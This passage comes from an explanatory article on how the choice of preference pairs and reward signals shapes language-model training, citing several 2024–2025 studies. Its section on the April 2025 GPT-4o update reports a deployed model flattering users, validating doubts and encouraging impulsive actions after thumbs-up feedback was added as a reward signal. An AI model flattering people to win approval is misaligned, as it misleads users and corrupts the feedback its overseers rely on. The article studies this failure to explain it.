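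| Gemma 9B as in the first row, with a weaker model writing the examples | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.2% |

One model's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 87.1% on safety and from 85.9% to 94.4% on reasoning. Results were less consistent on difficult chat questions, where RRM beat Crome in several comparisons. Leaving out the ties made the reward models worse.

The gains come partly from isolating attributes in the new pairs and partly from what the language model that wrote them had already learned about what makes an answer better. The gain was smaller when a weaker model wrote the pairs, which suggests that this prior learning matters, though a weaker model would also isolate attributes less cleanly.

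Srivastava and colleagues prove, for an idealised case, that the error in the fitted rewards depends mainly on the number of attributes that matter and the number of examples. It depends only on the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features, so a developer wouldn't need to list them all. The proof assumes that changing an attribute that matters doesn't change the irrelevant ones. Real edits often break this assumption. For example, adding a missing diagnosis also makes a response longer. The ties are partly meant to cover such cases.

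### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known deployed case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a longer account on 2 May.

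That account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes training with several separately weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up is a simple whole-response label because it rates one response without comparing it to another. A user who clicks it may have liked the advice, the praise or both.

Adding a second reward signal can change whether training encourages a behavior. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than a plain one, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points higher. Training on the main reward alone discourages flattery. But if the main reward has a weight of 0.6 and the thumbs signal 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher overall (−0.6 + 0.8), so training encourages flattery.

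OpenAI gave a similar explanation. The company believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift.

OpenAI did not establish that the thumbs data caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part". Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It published no weights and no results from a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would have tested the signal's effect directly.

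The account is stronger evidence about testing. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small share of users and got positive results on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a test that counts thumbs will record flattery as an improvement and miss the fault that the same kind of label helped create.

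### How the choice of pairs changes the lesson

Developers usually decide which responses annotators or judges compare, and this choice affects how much of the credit goes to the right place.

#### Small revisions

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that the two responses in a pair should differ as little as possible, because every irrelevant difference makes it harder to assign credit. They built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo revised Llama's answer, for example by correcting a count of Paris restaurants from two to three, and the revision became the chosen response. In the second, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch. In the third, GPT-4 Turbo judged pairs written by Llama, and in the fourth, it judged pairs written by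 other models.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The "best" columns show results for the best of the preference-training formulas the team tried, which included DPO.

| How the pairs arose | DPO, June version | Best, June version | DPO, August version | Best, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
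| Llama's answer and a revision of it | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
| Two Llama answers, judged | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| Two answers from other models, judged | +1.10 | +2.70 | +4.30 | +4.80 |
| Llama's answer and a fresh one from GPT-4 Turbo | −5.00 | −1.20 | −3.10 | +2.25 |

The first and last rows are the cleanest comparison, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses in both. The revised pairs did much better, so large uncontrolled differences between responses seem to do harm. The revised pairs' lead over judged pairs of Llama's own answers is less certain, because it shrank from 3.0 points in the June version to 0.6 in the August version, and each figure comes from the best of 18 checkpoints. On AlpacaEval, the judged pairs did better.

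The revised pairs needed the right training formula, APO-zero. DPO only widens the gap in likelihood between two responses, so it can make both less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. APO-zero explicitly makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

This is the closest evidence that mixed pairs harm training, but it is indirect. Llama's answers and fresh GPT-4 Turbo answers may have differed mostly in irrelevant details of style, and the researchers didn't measure how often the rejected answer was better in some respect.

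#### Responses that are too much alike

Training on pairs of similar responses can also harm a model. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. The lost probability can go to responses that nobody wanted. When they trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell in one setting from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

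A simplified version of their analysis shows how this can happen. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. Suppose there are only two, one for agreement and one for emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.3, 0.8) and "Yes" at (1, 0). Training moves the model in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0.3, −0.8). Each token gains or loses according to how well it lines up with that direction, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. The result is −0.3 for "No", −1.03 for "Never" and +0.3 for "Yes". Training has raised "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained most. This is because subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels most of the disagreement they share and leaves a direction that points slightly towards agreement.

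The same thing happened in a realistic setting, when Razin and colleagues tried to train models to refuse unsafe requests using pairs of each model's own responses. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of a small Gemma model fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose responses had the least similar representations in the model prevented the fall.

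How similar the two responses were in the model's internal representation predicted displacement, but the number of edits between them didn't. A developer therefore can't tell from the text alone whether changing "60 °C" to "38 °C" will produce a training pair that causes displacement.

This finding is not a reason to avoid mixed pairs, because it concerns responses of the same kind, such as two refusals, and mixed pairs usually differ in substance. Razin and colleagues also think that displacement is often harmless in general training, where the probability may go to other good answers.

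#### Two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that the chosen response doesn't have to be good. They trained Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The larger Qwen model was not much better than Tülu overall, and the smaller one was far worse. Tülu's average score on 11 benchmarks still rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 data, which relied on much stronger models, produced about the same score (63.0).

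In one of their controlled experiments, a small Llama model initially used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. When both answers had three headings, the average barely changed, at 6.1. DPO extended the difference far beyond anything in the data, and it would presumably do the same with an equally consistent unwanted difference.

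The Qwen labels were noisy. Geng and colleagues assumed that the larger model's answer was better, and their labels matched GPT-4o's in only 80.5% of cases. Using GPT-4o's labels instead gave a similar average, 62.9. This supports the view that errors in credit average out when the chosen responses are better overall.

They prove a version of this for logistic regression, where a student learns to prefer one teacher's answers to a weaker teacher's. Each model's quality is a number α, which equals 1 if the model is perfect. Training helps the student if

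(α_chosen − α_rejected) × (1 − α_student²) > α_student × s

Here s measures how closely the difference between the teachers aligns with the student's errors. With teachers at 0.5 and 0.3 and a student at 0.8, the left side is 0.072, so training helps if s is below 0.09. When a problem has very many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular and s is close to zero, so a weak pair of teachers can improve a stronger student.

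But language models trained on similar text may well share errors, which could make s larger. If the student already tends to say that yeast grows well at 60 °C and the chosen answers often repeat this, the error will not average out. Apart from such cases, this work implies that mixed pairs slow training by reducing the average difference in quality.

Training on some pairs made the model worse even though the chosen answer was probably better than the rejected one. Tülu's score fell when it was trained to prefer the largest Qwen model's answers to those of a Qwen model with 14 or 32 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues suspect that both answers were much better than Tülu's own and that DPO made Tülu less likely to produce either.

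#### Margins and overall quality

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, used a language model to score responses from 0 to 9, then trained the same Tülu model on pairs with different score gaps. A gap of two or three points worked best. A gap of one point lowered the average result by 1.3 points, and a gap of four or more lowered it by 5.4.

This is mildly reassuring about mixed pairs, because good and bad parts that offset each other produce small gaps, and small gaps do little harm. But a one-point gap can also come from two answers that are nearly the same, and an overall score can't distinguish the two cases.

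Absolute quality mattered more. Among pairs with similar gaps, those whose chosen answer scored at least 8 beat those whose chosen answer scored 6 or less by 9.4 points. Geng and colleagues succeeded with weak answers, but they too found smaller gains when the chosen answers were far below Tülu's level. Quality stopped mattering much only once the answers reached that level. Answers that scored 6 or less may have been below it, which would explain the apparent difference between the results.

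He and colleagues also found that the source of each response matters. Tülu's average score on three benchmarks was 29.4 when its own answers could be either chosen or rejected, 23.4 when they were always chosen, and 15.9 when they were always rejected. They suspect that the model learned to tell responses apart by source instead of quality, and that always rejecting its own answers suppressed good behaviour along with bad.

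That result could also explain why fresh GPT-4 Turbo answers failed in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiment. Llama's own answer was always the rejected one, whether it was paired with a fresh answer or a revision. But a revision keeps much of Llama's text, so training on the revised pairs would have suppressed less of it. Small revisions may therefore help partly because they stay close to the model's own writing.

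#### Varying how mixed the pairs are

These studies varied how alike the responses were, who wrote them and how far apart they scored. None varied how mixed the pairs were while keeping the overall margin fixed. Researchers could do this with two sets of pairs in which the same share of annotators, say 62%, prefers the winner. In the first set, the winner would be slightly better in one respect and equal in the rest. In the second, it would be much better in some respects and worse in others, like Response A. Researchers could then train a model on each set and compare how often the two models make false statements. If credit averages out, the rates should be about the same. If training reinforces a winner's errors along with its good parts, the second model's rate should be higher.
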